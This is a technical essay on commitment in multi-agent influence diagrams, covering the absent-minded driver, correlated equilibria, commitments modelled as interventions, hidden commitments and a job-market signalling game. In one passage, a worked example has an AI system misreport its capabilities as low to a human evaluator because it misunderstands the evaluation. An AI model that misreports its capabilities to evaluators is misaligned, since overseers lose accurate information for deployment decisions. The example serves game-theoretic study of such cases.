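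Fox and colleagues describe a mixed policy as randomising at the outset and then committing to the result. Bob needs the commitment mostly as a memory aid, because once he has submitted heads, he has no wish to confirm tails. He needs the arrow from the correlation node to his second move because it tells him what his first move was. But if he can consult a note of the plan, his forgetfulness no longer matters. Committing to a randomised plan makes more sense for a team whose members can agree on a plan beforehand but cannot communicate during play, a case that Fox and colleagues also discuss.

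How much randomisation an equilibrium needs depends on the loops among the rule nodes:

| Rule nodes | An equilibrium always exists in |
| --- | --- |
| no loops | deterministic policies |
| no loops within any one agent's rules (sufficient recall) | behavioural policies |
| any | mixed policies |

Bob's two rules are relevant to each other, so he lacks sufficient recall. An equilibrium in mixed policies always exists, but mixed policies can take far more numbers to describe. For an agent with ten yes-or-no decisions and no observations, a behavioural policy needs ten probabilities, while a mixed policy assigns a probability to each of 1,024 plans. Without sufficient recall, even deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioural policies exists is NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method can do it.

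### The absent-minded driver

Randomising once and sticking to the result can also do harm. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A motorway has two exits that look the same, and a driver who reaches one cannot remember whether the other came before it. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and taking neither is worth 1.

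Bob forgets what he chose, but the driver forgets whether he has chosen at all. In the mechanised graph, Bob has a separate rule node for each move. The driver has one rule node with arrows to both decisions, because he cannot follow different rules at junctions he cannot tell apart. Each arrow stands for a separate draw from the same rule.

If the driver continues with probability c at each junction, he takes the second exit with probability c(1 − c) and neither exit with probability c². His expected payoff is

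4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c²

The driver's expected utility is highest when he continues with probability c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. He has only two deterministic plans: exit whenever he can, which is worth 0, or keep going, which is worth 1. A mixed policy chooses randomly between these plans, so it is worth at most 1, because neither plan ever takes the second exit. Fox and colleagues prove that if the other agents' policies stay the same, an agent who is not absent-minded always has a deterministic plan at least as good as any behavioural policy, but an absent-minded agent may have no such plan.

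So if the driver commits to anything, he should commit to a way of randomising, such as rolling a die at every junction. Whether he needs to bind himself to it depends on how he reasons when he reaches a junction. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so at any junction he should believe that it is the first with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5.

Fox and colleagues follow an approach in which the driver controls only his present action and takes the rule at the other junction as given. Exiting is then worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if he is at the first junction, since he will exit at the second with probability 1/3, and 1 if he is at the second. Its expected value is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, the same as exiting, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

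Suppose instead that he expects whatever he decides now to apply at both junctions. With the same beliefs, continuing with probability c is worth

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c) = 1.6 + 1.2c − 1.8c²

This is highest at c = 1/3. He now wants to exit more often than he planned, although he has learned nothing unexpected. A driver who reasons this way would have to commit to his plan before setting out.

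### Recommendations are not commitments

A correlation node can also link the choices of several agents. In a correlated equilibrium of a MAID, the mediator draws a combination of complete plans, one for each agent, and recommends each agent its own plan. The correlation node holds this combination. It is a chance node here, because no player chooses its distribution. The agents' choices are still decision nodes, and each agent is free to disobey. If the recommendations are public, the correlation node has an arrow to every decision, so every agent sees the whole combination. If they are private, an intermediate node for each agent passes on only that agent's plan.

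Fox and colleagues use a job market with free signals. Alice is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and sends Bob a red or a blue signal. A job is worth 4 to her if she is hard-working and 6 if she is lazy. Bob gets 10 from hiring a hard worker, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from rejecting either, so he hires Alice only if he thinks the probability that she is hard-working is at least 3/5. If a signal won her the job, Alice would also send it when she was lazy. Bob therefore always rejects her, which gives Alice 0 and Bob 6.

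An ordinary correlated equilibrium cannot improve on this, because the mediator gives Alice a complete plan, such as "red if hard-working, blue if lazy". A lazy Alice can see from the plan which colour a hard-working Alice would send, and send the same one.

Fox and colleagues therefore define a MAID correlated equilibrium, in which agents receive each recommendation only when they reach the decision it concerns. The mediator can now pick a winning colour at random and reveal it to Alice only if she is hard-working. It tells a lazy Alice to send a colour chosen independently of the winning one. It then advises Bob to hire if the signal has the winning colour. A hard-working Alice always sends the winning colour and a lazy one sends it half the time, so a worker who sends it is hard-working with probability 2/3, which is high enough for Bob to hire. Alice's expected payoff is now ½ × 4 + ½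 × ½ × 6 = 3.5, and Bob's is 6.5.

Both players obey because they cannot do better given what they know, and neither has committed to anything. The mediator must be bound, however, because the scheme works only if both players can rely on it to draw the colour as announced and to hide the colour from a lazy Alice.

Without a mediator, Alice could do better by committing to a signalling rule that Bob knows. She always sends red if she is hard-working, and sends red with probability 2/3 if she is lazy. After red, Bob believes that she is hard-working with probability exactly 3/5, which is just enough to make him willing to hire her. If she sent red slightly less often when lazy, he would strictly prefer to hire her. Alice gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 2/3 × 6 = 4, and Bob gets 6 again. But a lazy Alice has to send blue a third of the time and lose a job that red would have won her, so she would ignore a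 recommendation to do that.

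## 2024: commitment as an intervention on a decision rule

Alice's signalling rule earns her 4 only if something binds her to it. Mishra and colleagues model the binding as an intervention that sets Alice's rule node in the mechanised graph to the chosen rule before Bob chooses his own. Their framework also covers commitments that only some agents know about.

### Four basic interventions

Mishra and colleagues build every change to a causal game out of four operations. In the job-market game, these might be:

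| Operation | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Replace the table of an ordinary node | every worker attends university |
| Fix a rule node or a parameter node | the firm's rule is to reject everyone |
| Add a node | workers sit a test, and the firm sees the result |
| Remove a node | the firm abolishes the test |

Other changes are combinations or special cases of these. Deleting the edge from D¹ to D², for example, hides the worker's education from the firm. The order of interventions can matter, because when two interventions set the same node to different values, the later one overrides the earlier one.

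Mishra and colleagues prove that the four operations are enough to carry out any intervention. Their proof adds every node of the new game, removes every node of the old one, and gives each rule node its new standard for acceptable rules. Because this replaces the whole game, the theorem doesn't help anyone find a small or realistic intervention.

### What a commitment cuts

Commitment uses the second operation. If the leader in the two-action game commits to a rule π¹, the intervention is do(Π¹ = π¹), where Π¹ is the leader's rule node. With the action unseen, it has these effects on the mechanised graph:

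| Arrow | Before | After the leader commits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| leader's payoffs → leader's rule | present | cut |
| follower's rule → leader's rule | present | cut |
| leader's rule → leader's action | present | present |
| leader's rule → follower's rule | present | present |
| follower's payoffs → follower's rule | present | present |

Once the arrows into the leader's rule are removed, the rule no longer has to be a best response, so it can be B, which an uncommitted leader would never play. The follower's rule must still be a best response, and it has an incoming arrow from the leader's rule, so the follower takes B into account.

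The intervention leaves out what stops the leader from going back on its rule and what it gives up to bind itself. In Schelling's house example, the intervention would represent the buyer's position after he made the bet, but not the bet itself.

### A formal definition

These tools let us state the working definition of a commitment equilibrium precisely. Let C be a set of decisions in a MAID M, and let κ contain one decision rule for each decision in C. Let M[κ] be the MAID formed from M by turning each decision in C into a chance node with its rule in κ as its probability table. This is Koller and Milch's smaller MAID, and Liu and colleagues also use this notation.

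A commitment equilibrium of M under κ is a policy profile (κ, π) in which π is a Nash equilibrium of M[κ]. If πⁱ contains agent i's rules for its decisions outside C, this means that

EUⁱ(κ, πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ EUⁱ(κ, σⁱ, π⁻ⁱ)

for every agent i and every alternative σⁱ for those same decisions. An agent may have decisions both inside and outside C, in which case it best responds at the free ones and takes its own fixed rules as given. If C contains every decision, any profile qualifies, because nobody has anything left to choose. Requiring π to be subgame perfect in M[κ] gives a stricter version.

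In the two-action game, committing to B gives one commitment equilibrium, (B, R), while the tie that occurs when T has probability 2/3 gives infinitely many.

The closest published counterpart to M[κ] is the "partial-post-policy MAID". Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) define it in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* as a MAID with fixed rules for some of its decisions. They use it to describe how one agent models the others, and they treat an agent whose rules are all fixed as part of the environment. They don't name or study its equilibria as the results of commitment.

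### A rule or an action

Committing to an action means committing to a rule that ignores what the agent observes, which can be much less useful than committing to a rule that uses it. If Alice commits to sending red whether or not she is hard-working, Bob learns nothing from the signal and rejects her, so she gets 0. To get 4, she has to commit to a rule that depends on her temperament.

Intervening on a decision also changes the graph differently from intervening on a decision rule. In the job-market game, setting the worker's decision node to "attend university" cuts the arrows into that node from the worker's temperament and the worker's rule. The worker's rule then has no effect on anything, so the arrow from it to the firm's rule disappears as well. Mishra and colleagues call this a side effect. If the intervention instead sets the worker's rule node to "always attend", the firm faces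 the same workers and has the same best responses, but the arrows out of the rule node remain. One could then replace the rule with another and trace how the firm would respond.

Mishra and colleagues use the side effect as a design tool. A designer can make the firm's best hiring rule independent of the worker's rule by either fixing the firm's rule or cutting every path that makes the worker's rule relevant. They point out that fixing the firm's rule goes against the spirit of mechanism design, which tries to influence agents while leaving them free to choose. The same objection applies to committing an agent from outside, unless the agent has asked to be committed.

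### Who knows of the commitment

In Hammond and colleagues' framework, either every agent or no agent can adapt to an intervention. Mishra and colleagues allow each agent to know about any subset of the interventions. They arrange the interventions in an ordered list of sets P₀, P₁, …, Pₘ and divide the agents into groups A₀, A₁, …, Aₘ. An agent in group Aⱼ knows about the interventions in P₀ through Pⱼ when it chooses its decision rules.

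For example, suppose two prisoners, Alice and Bob, can each cooperate or defect. They serve one year each if both cooperate and two each if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, for a total of four years. Now suppose both would go free if both cooperated, but only Alice knows this. In the game she sees, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium. If she is equally likely to play her part in either equilibrium while Bob defects, the reward for cooperation raises the expected total to ½ × 5 + ½ × 4 = 4.5 years.

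This result depends on Alice treating the two equilibria as equally plausible. In the game she sees, defecting is as good for her as cooperating if Bob cooperates, and better if he defects. If there is even a small chance that Bob defects by mistake, she should defect, so trembling-hand perfection would exclude the cooperative equilibrium and leave the total at four years.

Mishra and colleagues prove that a suitable list of interventions exists whatever each agent knows, even if two agents each have a secret. They show one agent its version of the game, undo the interventions that produced it, and then show the next agent its own version. The list in the proof ends with the last agent's version, so computing payoffs requires adding a final step that restores the actual game.

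Algorithm 1 solves the game by working through the groups in order. In each round, it applies the new interventions, picks an equilibrium of the resulting game, and fixes the rules of the agents in that group. Later groups respond to these rules. This approach makes sense if each group knows everything that earlier groups knew, but not if the agents each have private information.

Suppose that in the two-action game, a secret bonus makes B the leader's better action, while a secret subsidy adds 1 to all of the follower's payoffs. The follower doesn't know about the bonus, so it should expect T and play L. But if the leader comes first in the list, the algorithm has already fixed the leader's rule at B by the follower's turn, and the follower plays R. If the follower comes first, it plays L, so the answer depends on a list order that corresponds to nothing in the scenario.

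### Testing the visible and hidden commitments

In a simpler case, a leader commits to B, and the follower may or may not know about it. In both versions, P₀ is empty and P₁ contains the commitment. The follower belongs to group A₁ if it knows of the commitment and to A₀ if it does not.

| | Visible commitment | Hidden commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium in round 0 | (T, L) | (T, L) |
| Rules fixed in round 0 | leader's T | leader's T, follower's L |
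| Intervention in round 1 | leader's rule becomes B | leader's rule becomes B |
| Follower in round 1 | chooses R | has already settled on L |
| Outcome | (B, R) | (B, L) |
| Leader's payoff | 3 | 1 |
| Follower's payoff | 2 | 0 |

Mishra and colleagues also give 3 for the visible commitment, but 2 for the hidden one. The hidden commitment leads to (B, L), where their own payoff table gives the leader 1. The leader gets 2 at (T, L), the outcome without commitment. The error makes a hidden commitment to B seem harmless, when it halves the leader's payoff.

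The algorithm as printed also has two steps in the wrong order. It fixes the rules of each group before it applies that round's interventions, so the follower would settle on L even when the commitment is visible, and both columns would end at (B, L). The explanation in the text and the worked examples all require the order used in the table. (The formula for the visible commitment also has the leader committing to T, where the text says B.)

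There is a further problem with the optimal commitment, which Mishra and colleagues derive as playing T with probability 2/3, for a payoff of 11/3. Their derivation assumes that the follower plays L only if the probability of T is strictly above 2/3, which settles the tie in the leader's favour. But Algorithm 1 picks uniformly among equilibria. If the follower is equally likely to play L or R at the tie, the leader expects

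½ × 5/3 + ½ × 11/3 = 8/3

or about 2.67. Sampling uniformly from all the follower's mixtures gives the same average. This is less than the 3.5 that the leader gets by playing T half the time, so 2/3 is not optimal under the algorithm's own rule for choosing equilibria.

Uniform sampling is also ambiguous when a game has infinitely many equilibria. The job-market game has several families of them, with no obvious way to weight them relative to each other. Reporting the range of results over all equilibria, as Hammond and colleagues do, is safer than reporting the result from a single sample.

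Mishra and colleagues state that the algorithm always finishes when agents play best responses, because a Nash equilibrium always exists. But their definition of a causal game has no recall condition, and forgetful Bob's game has no equilibrium in the policies they use. Gal and Pfeffer make the same claim about MAIDs, but their definition rules out forgetting.

The claim does hold under Fox and colleagues' condition of sufficient recall (no loops within any one agent's rules). Turning some decisions into chance nodes cannot create new loops among the remaining rule nodes, so if M has sufficient recall, M[κ] does too, and a commitment equilibrium exists for every κ.

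### An explicit commitment node

The intervention model takes the commitment as given. To model the leader's choice of commitment, one can add a leader decision node K whose values are the rules the leader could commit to. The leader's original decision D¹ becomes a chance node distributed according to the chosen rule, and an information edge from K to D² lets the follower observe the rule.

A commitment node can be based on the node that Fox and colleagues add for mixed policies, since the values of both are whole policies. But in their model the agent's later decisions remain decision nodes because the agent is free to depart from the policy, whereas a commitment node has to remove that freedom.

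In the two-action game, suppose K offers four rules:

| Probability of T | Follower's best response | Leader's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | R | 3 |
| 1/2 | R | 3.5 |
| 2/3 | L, R or any mixture | between 5/3 and 11/3 |
| 1 | L | 2 |

The follower now needs a response to every value of K, including those the leader doesn't choose. The follower can therefore again make the empty threat to play L whatever the leader does, which would leave the leader with 2. Excluding this threat again requires subgame perfection.

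In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the leader's choice depends on how the follower would break the tie at 2/3. If the follower would play R with probability r there, committing to 2/3 gives the leader an expected payoff of 5/3 + 2r, which exceeds 3.5 only if r is above 11/12. The leader gets 3.5 in some subgame perfect equilibria and up to 11/3 in others. Offering more rules just below 2/3 narrows this range of payoffs.

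The two models also differ in how they handle secret commitments. Without the edge from K to D², the follower has to guess the commitment, so the game is equivalent to the original simultaneous game. The leader commits to T and gets 2. A hidden commitment to B would lower the leader's payoff by 1, so the leader would not choose it and it never occurs in equilibrium. The intervention model still shows what would happen if something bound the leader to B.

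Published equilibrium concepts with "commitment" in their names tend to resemble the explicit node more than the intervention. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) defines the one with the closest name, the "δ-commitment equilibrium". Players first go through rounds in which they commit to pay one another or to destroy some of their own payoff. Once at least one of them votes to stop, they play an ordinary simultaneous game. A δ-commitment equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the whole process. The players therefore commit to payments rather than decision rules, and their commitments must themselves be optimal. The definition given above fixes κ from outside and also covers commitments that an agent would regret.

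*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) likewise treats commitments as observed moves. Its definition selects an equilibrium of the remaining game after every possible public commitment, then requires the commitments to be optimal given those equilibria. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents propose a joint plan and each decides whether to commit to it. The plan binds them only if they all commit.

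### How hard it is to compute

A commitment leaves fewer decisions to solve, but the remaining problem may still be hard. Fox and colleagues study how the difficulty grows with the size of the MAID, assuming that no node has too many parents for its table to stay small:

| Question | General MAIDs | Tree-like MAIDs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can an agent get more than a given payoff against fixed rules? | NP^PP-complete | NP-complete |
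| Is a given policy profile a Nash equilibrium? | coNP^PP-complete | coNP-complete |

"Tree-like" here means that the graph has bounded treewidth, where treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. PP refers to problems as hard as deciding whether a probability in a Bayesian network exceeds some threshold. Finding a good policy in a general MAID is hard because there are many policies and evaluating each one requires such a calculation. A tree-like graph makes the calculation easy but does not reduce the number of policies.

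The first row applies directly to a game with a single follower, since the commitment gives the follower a fixed rule to respond to. Working out the effect of one commitment is therefore hard in general, even before searching for the best one. The problem is PP-complete if the follower has only a few decisions, each with few parents, and takes polynomial time if the graph is also tree-like. Even if every decision is fixed, computing the payoffs is PP-complete in general.

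Commitment can make an equilibrium easier to find by removing a loop among the agents' rule nodes. Fox and colleagues show that if all the agents' rule nodes together contain no loop, one can find an equilibrium in deterministic policies in polynomial time, as long as each decision has few parents and best responses are easy to compute. The job-market game has a loop, but the firm's commitment removes it by leaving only the worker's rule.

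For small games, Mishra and colleagues point to PyCID, a Python library for causal influence diagrams that finds Nash equilibria of causal games. Hammond and colleagues also provided open-source code for computing equilibrium refinements in MAIDs. By the definition above, one can use such tools to study a given commitment by replacing the committed decision with a chance node and solving the resulting game. Finding the optimal commitment also requires searching over the possible tables for that chance node. The linear programs described earlier can do this if the leader makes only one decision.

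### Responding to a commitment with an intervention

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study a leader that commits to a prediction formula. The follower sees the formula and then intervenes in the world that the leader is trying to predict. In their example, an insurer uses a car's safety features and colour to predict the probability of a claim. Adding safety features lowers both the predicted risk and the true risk, but changing the colour can lower the prediction without changing the true risk.

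To see how this can hurt the insurer, suppose that half of all drivers have red cars and a 20% chance of a claim, and the rest have a 10% chance. The average squared error of the predictions is:

| Prediction | Before drivers respond | After drivers respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% for red cars, 10% for others | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| 15% for everyone | 0.1275 | 0.1275 |

Colour improves the predictions on past data. But once the insurer commits to using it, every driver chooses another colour and gets a predicted risk of 10%, although the average risk is still 15%. The insurer would have done better to ignore colour.

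An insurer can protect itself by predicting claims only from their direct causes, because drivers can then change the predictions only by changing those causes. Kühne and colleagues show that the insurer can often do better by also using other variables whose relation to claims the drivers cannot disturb. They prove that, for two common kinds of follower objective, predicting from a set of variables called the stable blanket is never worse for the leader than predicting from the direct causes alone. The insurer doesn't need to know exactly what the drivers want.

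They define the leader's problem by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the way worst for the leader, though they note that one could instead average over the follower's best responses. Mishra and colleagues' optimal commitment to 2/3 would fail under either assumption.

### Guiding one agent in a group

Liu and colleagues aim to steer a group of learning agents by guiding just one. They add a "pre-decision" node as a parent of that agent's decision. The node passes on guidance towards an additional goal, such as following a human convention in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own.

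This differs from commitment because the guided agent keeps choosing and learning. The guidance also changes the agent's payoff by adding a reward for the additional goal. The aim is to select one of several equilibria that are equally good for the main task, whereas a commitment can produce an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the original game.

In experiments on Hanabi and a navigation task, agents that learned independently with this guidance did about as well as agents trained together, and sometimes better. Rewarding the guided agent without the extra node also achieved the additional goal, but the agents did worse on the main task. Guiding every agent gave similar results on the main task but was often less successful at achieving the additional goal. The modeller must know the diagram's structure, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in realistic settings.

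### When agents disagree about the game

When a commitment is hidden, the leader and the follower have different beliefs about which game they are playing. Foxabbott and colleagues extend MAIDs to such disagreements by giving each agent beliefs about which MAID is correct, about what the other agents believe, and so on.

The main example is an AI system that misunderstands how a human is evaluating it. The system has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and reports them as high or low. The human can see the true level and wants to deploy the system only if its report is honest. But the system believes that the human sees only the report and that the human wants to deploy a system with low capabilities. It therefore always reports low capabilities, and if its capabilities are high, the human doesn't deploy it. This behaviour is not an equilibrium of either the actual game or the game the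 system believes it is playing.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists in their framework if there are finitely many possible games and every agent has perfect recall. But they consider it a poor guide to behaviour. When the commitment to B is hidden, for example, the follower believes in a game where the leader is free to choose. Since the believed game is not the actual one, the definition doesn't require the leader's rule in that game to be sensible. The follower could therefore play R in a Nash equilibrium because it expects a free leader to play B, even though a free leader would always prefer T.

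The proposed alternative is to build up the agents' reasoning in layers. At the lowest layer, an agent takes everyone else's rules as fixed and finds its best response. An agent at the next layer takes that response as fixed, and so on up to the actual agents. In the two-action game, the follower works out that a free leader would play T whatever the follower does, and so plays L. The result is again (B, L), with a payoff of 1 for the leader.

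The same framework can describe a follower that only suspects a commitment. Suppose the follower believes with probability b that the leader is bound to B, and otherwise expects T. Its expected payoff is then 1 − b from L and 2b from R, so it prefers R whenever b is above 1/3. A leader bound to B would then get 3, the same as if the follower were certain of the commitment.

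## How the set of equilibria changes when a decision rule is committed

In the two-action game, the leader's commitment to B replaces the only Nash equilibrium, (T, L), with (B, R). In other games, a commitment leaves some of the old equilibria in place or adds new ones alongside them. In a commitment equilibrium, the committed rules κ stay fixed, and the other rules form a Nash equilibrium of M[κ], the diagram in which the committed decisions are chance nodes. The comparisons below follow from this definition, and each was tested on a small game.

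### Which equilibria survive

Suppose π is a Nash equilibrium of M, and some agents commit to exactly the rules they follow in π. Then π is also an equilibrium of M[κ]. An agent in M[κ] can change only its uncommitted rules, so any policy it could switch to was already available in M, where no agent could gain by switching.

The commitment can also create new equilibria. In the job-market game with half the workers hard-working, one family of equilibria has every worker attending university, while the firm hires all graduates and would hire a non-graduate with probability 3/5 or less. If the worker commits to always attending, all of these equilibria survive, and new ones appear in which the firm would hire a non-graduate with any probability above 3/5, up to and including 1. Without the commitment, a lazy worker would skip university if that probability were above 3/5.

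In this case the new equilibria lead to the same outcome as the old ones, but with several followers they may not. In the café example, two friends want to meet at the same café, and a third person wants to join at least one of them. All three going to café A is a Nash equilibrium. If the third person commits to A, the friends may still go there, but they may also meet at B, which leaves the third person with a payoff of 0. Committing to an equilibrium rule therefore does not guarantee the equilibrium payoff.

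The survival result can fail for subgame perfect equilibria, because turning a decision into a chance node can create new subgames. For example, the entry game could include a supplier that chooses how much to deliver to the incumbent without seeing whether the entrant has entered. Neither firm sees the amount before acting. The supplier's profit depends on what both firms do, and the incumbent's depends slightly on the delivery, but after entry the incumbent always does better to accommodate than to fight, whatever the amount. Any subgame containing the incumbent's decision must then contain the supplier's, and therefore the entrant's too. The only such subgame is the whole game, so the equilibrium in which the incumbent threatens to fight is subgame perfect. Once the supplier commits to an amount, a subgame can contain its delivery without containing the entrant's decision. The incumbent's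 reply to entry becomes a subgame of its own, and the equilibrium is no longer subgame perfect because fighting is not the incumbent's best reply there.

### All possible commitments together

For a fixed set of committed decisions, the commitment equilibria across all possible κ include every Nash equilibrium of the original game, since each one remains an equilibrium when its own rules for those decisions are committed. A commitment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the original game exactly when the committed agents are also best responding, because all other agents best respond by definition.

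In the two-action game, every probability p of playing T that the leader might commit to gives at least one commitment equilibrium. T is always worth 1 more to the leader than B, so a leader who could secretly break its commitment would gain 1 − p by always playing T. This gain is zero only at p = 1, which makes it the only Nash equilibrium. At the optimal commitment, p = 2/3, the gain is 1/3.

The set of commitment equilibria includes every Nash equilibrium, so the leader's best commitment equilibrium is at least as good for the leader as its best Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than von Stengel and Zamir's for two players.

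Checking whether a committed agent is best responding requires testing its whole policy, not each rule separately. Suppose forgetful Bob submits heads and confirms heads, and Alice shows heads. Bob loses 1. If he changes only one of his two choices, he forfeits and still loses 1, but changing both to tails would win him 1. This profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, but it is a commitment equilibrium if Bob has committed only to his first choice.

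Bob's game has no Nash equilibrium in policies that randomise separately at each decision, but it has commitment equilibria. If Alice commits to tossing a fair coin, Bob cannot do better than submitting and confirming heads, and both get 0 on average.

### What one commitment removes

Committing to a particular decision rule removes every Nash equilibrium that uses a different rule. If the worker commits to never attending university, the firm meets only non-graduates, half of them hard-working, and hires them all, so the worker gets 5. The commitment removes the equilibria in which some or all workers attend, which gave the worker 4 or 3.5. The worker has no reason to break it, because never attending is a best response to being hired anyway, so the commitment only selects among equilibria that already existed.

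The publicly known lottery for university places, by contrast, replaces every Nash equilibrium with a new one. Whether the worker's utility of 4.25 is an improvement depends on which equilibrium the agents would otherwise have played.

The definition does not specify which equilibrium to compare with. Besides checking every equilibrium or reporting a range, Hammond and colleagues mention assigning probabilities to the equilibria. When judging a change to a game, Mishra and colleagues require the worst equilibrium afterwards to be at least as good as the best one before. The lottery does not meet this standard for the worker's payoff, but the commitment never to attend does, because the worker gets 5 in every equilibrium that remains.

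### When a commitment can reach another agent

A commitment sets a rule node in the mechanised graph, and its effects travel along the arrows. If no directed path leads from the committed rule to another agent's rule, the commitment cannot change which rules that agent may follow in equilibrium.

In a game where each agent decides once, there may be rules that no path from the committed rule reaches. No arrow enters this group from the committed rule or from anything downstream of it, since such an arrow would complete a path. Whether the rules in the group are best responses therefore depends only on one another and on the game's parameters, which the commitment doesn't change. So the same combinations of these rules are mutual best responses before and after the commitment. Each combination also extends to an equilibrium of the full game, because the remaining agents always have an equilibrium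 among themselves.

An agent cannot use a commitment to improve on a best response if its rules have no path to anyone else's, because the others behave as they might have anyway and the commitment only limits the agent's own choices. In the tree game, Koller and Milch's test finds no path from Alice's poisoning rule to Bob's rule for calling the doctor. If Alice publicly commits never to poison the tree, Bob still calls the doctor only if the tree is sick. Alice can build after the doctor's occasional visits, which is worth 0.2 to her instead of 0.5, while Bob's payoff rises from 6.5 to 9.3.

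Committing to one decision rule can affect another only if the graph has a path from the first to the second, but a path does not guarantee an effect. In the two-action game, the graph has an arrow from the follower's rule to the leader's, but if the follower commits to R, the leader still plays T and the follower gets 0 instead of 1. Hammond and colleagues allow for this in their method for keeping the rules that an intervention could not have affected. The method starts with every rule that the intervention cannot reach. It then goes through the other rules in order, one strongly connected component at a time, and keeps each component whose set of acceptable responses has not changed.

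The answer also depends on which test is used to draw the arrows. In the job market where the firm cares only about the degree, hiring a graduate gives the firm 3 and rejecting one gives −1, while hiring a non-graduate gives −2 and rejecting one gives 0. The firm sees the degree, so it doesn't need to know the worker's rule to choose well in each case, and there is no arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's under the test for subgame perfection. There is one under the wider test for Nash equilibrium, because the worker's rule determines whether the firm ever meets a graduate.

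This arrow matters in one Nash equilibrium, where the firm rejects everyone and no worker attends. Rejecting graduates would cost the firm money, but there are none to reject. If the worker commits to always attending, the firm meets graduates and hires them, so the worker's payoff rises from 0 to 3.5. Under subgame perfection, the worker gets 3.5 without committing, because the firm's threat to reject graduates is not credible.

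Mishra and colleagues measure the robustness of such an arrow as the smallest number of ordinary nodes one must intervene on to remove it. In the original job market, this number is one for the arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's, because intervening on the worker's decision removes it.

### The job market with a committed firm

So far only the worker has committed in the job-market game. The firm can gain from committing too, and its case is small enough to solve completely. Let g be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and r the probability that it hires a non-graduate. A hard worker gets 5g − 1 from attending and 5r from staying away. A lazy worker gets 5g − 2 and 5r. What each type does depends only on the difference:

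| g − r | Hard worker | Lazy worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 1/5 | stays away | stays away |
| between 1/5 and 2/5 | attends | stays away |
| above 2/5 | attends | attends |

At exactly 1/5 a hard worker is indifferent, and at exactly 2/5 a lazy one is.

The firm wants hard workers to attend university and lazy ones to stay away, so that education reveals the worker's type. No Nash equilibrium achieves this, because if only hard workers attended, the firm would hire only graduates, and lazy workers would then attend as well.

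Let H be the overall probability that a hard worker gets the job and L the probability that a lazy one does. A hard worker brings the firm 3H − (1 − H), and a lazy one −2L. With equal numbers of each, the firm expects

½(4H − 1) − ½ × 2L = 2H − L − ½

In the equilibria where everyone attends or nobody does, H and L are both 1, and the firm gets 0.5. In the remaining equilibrium, half the hard workers attend, and the firm hires every graduate and 4/5 of the others. Then H = 0.9 and L = 0.8, and the firm again gets 0.5. Its payoff is the same each time because hiring everyone is one of its best responses in every equilibrium, so what it learns from a degree doesn't raise its payoff.

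The firm now commits to hiring every graduate and hiring non-graduates with probability 3/5. Hard workers get 4 from attending and 3 from staying away, so they attend. Lazy workers get 3 either way. If they stay away, H = 1 and L = 3/5, and the firm gets 2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.9.

No other commitment gives the firm more. Its payoff can be written as H + (H − L) − ½, and H is at most 1. It remains to show that H − L is at most 2/5:

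- If lazy workers always attend, g − r is at least 2/5, so hard workers attend too and H = L.
- If lazy workers sometimes stay away, g − r is at most 2/5. Since H and L both lie between r and g, they can differ by more than 2/5 only if r is larger than g, but then nobody attends and H = L.

The firm's payoff is therefore at most 1 + 2/5 − 1/2 = 0.9.

The committed rule, which hires non-graduates with probability 3/5, leaves lazy workers indifferent between attending and staying away. The rule also belongs to a Nash equilibrium, one of a family in which everyone attends and the firm hires non-graduates with probability at most 3/5. That equilibrium must survive the commitment, and it gives the firm only 0.5. The commitment adds the equilibrium in which lazy workers stay away. If the firm instead commits to hiring non-graduates with probability 0.61, lazy workers strictly prefer to stay away,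 the old equilibrium disappears, and the firm is guaranteed 0.89.

Once only lazy workers apply without a degree, the firm could raise its payoff from 0.9 to 1.5 by rejecting them all. But its commitment requires it to keep hiring 60% of them so that they don't go to university.

| | Hard worker | Lazy worker | Average worker | Firm | Chance of a job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody attends | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
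| Half the hard workers attend | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Everyone attends | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Firm commits, lazy workers stay away | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

(For the second row, Mishra and colleagues give the chance of a job as 9/10, but that is the chance for a hard worker only.)

If every worker would otherwise attend university, the commitment helps the firm and hurts nobody. Lazy workers lose the job two times in five, which lowers their payoff by 2 on average, but they gain 2 by not attending university. If no worker would otherwise attend, the same commitment lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, and raises the firm's by 0.4.

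### Committing to part of a policy

An agent with several decisions may be able to commit at only some of them. Suppose that Alice can give up building the patio, perhaps by selling the paving stones, but cannot bind herself not to poison Bob's tree. Without a patio, the poison is useless to her, so she leaves the tree alone. Committing on the patio changes her behaviour on the poison because there is an arrow from her patio rule to her poisoning rule. Her payoff falls from 0.5 to 0, and Bob's rises from 6.5 to 9.3. Alice would not make this commitment for nothing, but Bob gains more than enough to pay her for it.

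The firm could likewise commit to only half of its hiring rule. If it commits only to hiring graduates, it gains nothing. Its payoff is 0.5 in every equilibrium, because it still prefers to reject non-graduates when all of them are lazy. If it instead commits only to hiring 3/5 of non-graduates, the equilibrium worth 0.9 exists, because the firm is willing to hire graduates when all of them are hard-working.

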